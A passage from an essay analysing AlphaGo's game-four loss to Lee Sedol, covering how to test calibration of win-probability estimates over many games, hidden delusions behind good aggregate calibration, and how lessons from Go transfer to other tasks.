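There is also a selection effect, since people study game four because AlphaGo lost it. If a program estimates its chance of winning at 70% and then loses, any reasonable estimate has to fall at some point, so the drop adds almost no evidence beyond the loss itself. The 70% also came from a network trained on AlphaGo's games against itself. It could have been well calibrated for those games and still too high or too low against Lee.

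AlphaGo's estimate may have been reasonable as a probability of winning, even though at some point between the wedge and move 87 it was wrong about who would win with best play.

#### What a record of many games would show

Calibration is easy to test with many games. If the program's estimated chance of winning reaches 70% in each of 100 independent games, it should win about 70 of them, with a standard error of 4.6. A program that wins only 55 is almost certainly overconfident. Another test is to count the games in which the estimate later falls to 20%. Even at the highest rate that calibration allows, 50 or more such falls in 100 games would happen less than 1% of the time.

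The size of the swings offers another test. Nobody can predict the next change in a calibrated estimate from what is already known, so the changes are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the final result. For an estimate that starts at $p_0$ and ends at 0 or 1,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = p_0(1-p_0)$$

Starting from 70%, the squared changes in a program's win estimate should add up to 0.21 per game on average. A single drop from 70% to 20% contributes 0.25, so one game can easily exceed the average. A program whose average stays above 0.21 over hundreds of games is changing its estimates too much.

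A record used to check the program's estimates of its chance of winning has to include games that it plays to the end. If it resigns whenever its estimate falls to 20%, it loses all of those games, and nobody learns whether 20% was right.

A program can be well calibrated overall and still have delusions. For example, it might estimate its chance of winning at 70% in each of 100 games. If it has a delusion in 20 of them, where its real chance is 20%, and its real chance in the other 80 is 82.5%, it can expect to win 4 of the first group and 66 of the second. The total is 70, exactly as predicted. Finding the delusions requires splitting the games by something visible before the result, which again requires measuring unfamiliarity. A calibration table that lumped all positions together would have falsely reassured DeepMind in 2016.

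### Move 37 became the lesson

By 2026 the match was famous mainly for AlphaGo's surprising move 37 in game two. Hassabis singled out that move as proof of AI's potential in his essay for the tenth anniversary, Kyunghyang Shinmun reported. Google DeepMind (2026) wrote that AlphaEvolve, its system for discovering algorithms, had its own "Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects accounts of creative behaviour by AI systems, also focuses on move 37 in its account of the match. A textbook, *Learning to Play* (2026), mentions that Lee won game four "by a beautiful move" but leaves out AlphaGo's reply.

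Move 37 is good evidence that a program can find strong moves that experts would reject, but it does not show that a program's strange outputs should always be trusted. Kyunghyang Shinmun recalls that people at first took move 37 for a mistake by AlphaGo. At move 79 AlphaGo really did make a mistake, and people had no simple way to tell. Someone who always trusted AlphaGo's odd moves would have been right in most of the match but would have lost game four with it. That is an excellent result for a Go match, but whether it is acceptable elsewhere depends on how much harm the one failure would do.

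### How far Go resembles other tasks

Yudkowsky pointed out that Go is much less rich than the real world and that people know its rules completely. In one respect, this makes AlphaGo's failure more worrying, because DeepMind had an exact simulator, unlimited practice games and an undisputed result for each, and AlphaGo still had delusions when it played in Seoul. Designers of most other systems have none of these advantages.

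Go is also harsher than most tasks because it has an opponent. Lee was trying to bring about the positions AlphaGo handled worst, while no one chooses a patient's illness or tomorrow's weather to exploit gaps in a program's training data. The rate of one delusion in five games therefore can't be used to estimate how often a medical or weather program will fail. Go is more comparable to spam filtering, fraud detection and other tasks with real opponents.

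AlphaGo's repair may transfer to other systems even less well than its failure. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a running record of what a learning system optimises and how it behaves after release. One of its illustrations is a program that smooths traffic near a motorway exit in California. In the example, the program performs worse on the real road than in simulation, and the engineers discover that they simulated too short a stretch. After residents complain, the engineers also learn that the program slows down diesel vehicles. More practice in the faulty simulator would have fixed neither problem. They also have no equivalent of a game result to help them weigh faster traffic against the complaints.

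Consistency checks still work when no right answer is known. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. In 10.9% of the pairs, the sum was more than 20 percentage points off 100%. When the researchers instructed the model to consider both questions together, the share fell to 2.9%. But on a different check, which rephrased the same question in several ways, the share of large contradictions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. GPT-4 is long out of date, and these rates can't be applied to current models. The pattern is still relevant to Huang's report that AlphaGo now answered the wedge correctly, because here too the tested fault improved while a related one did not.

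The 37.5% limit applies to any calibrated probability of a yes-or-no outcome, whether it concerns a Go game, a court case or a company's survival. Calibration is harder to check outside games because there are fewer outcomes to compare with the estimate. A court decides a case only once, whereas a Go program can test a 70% estimate by playing thousands more games from the same position.
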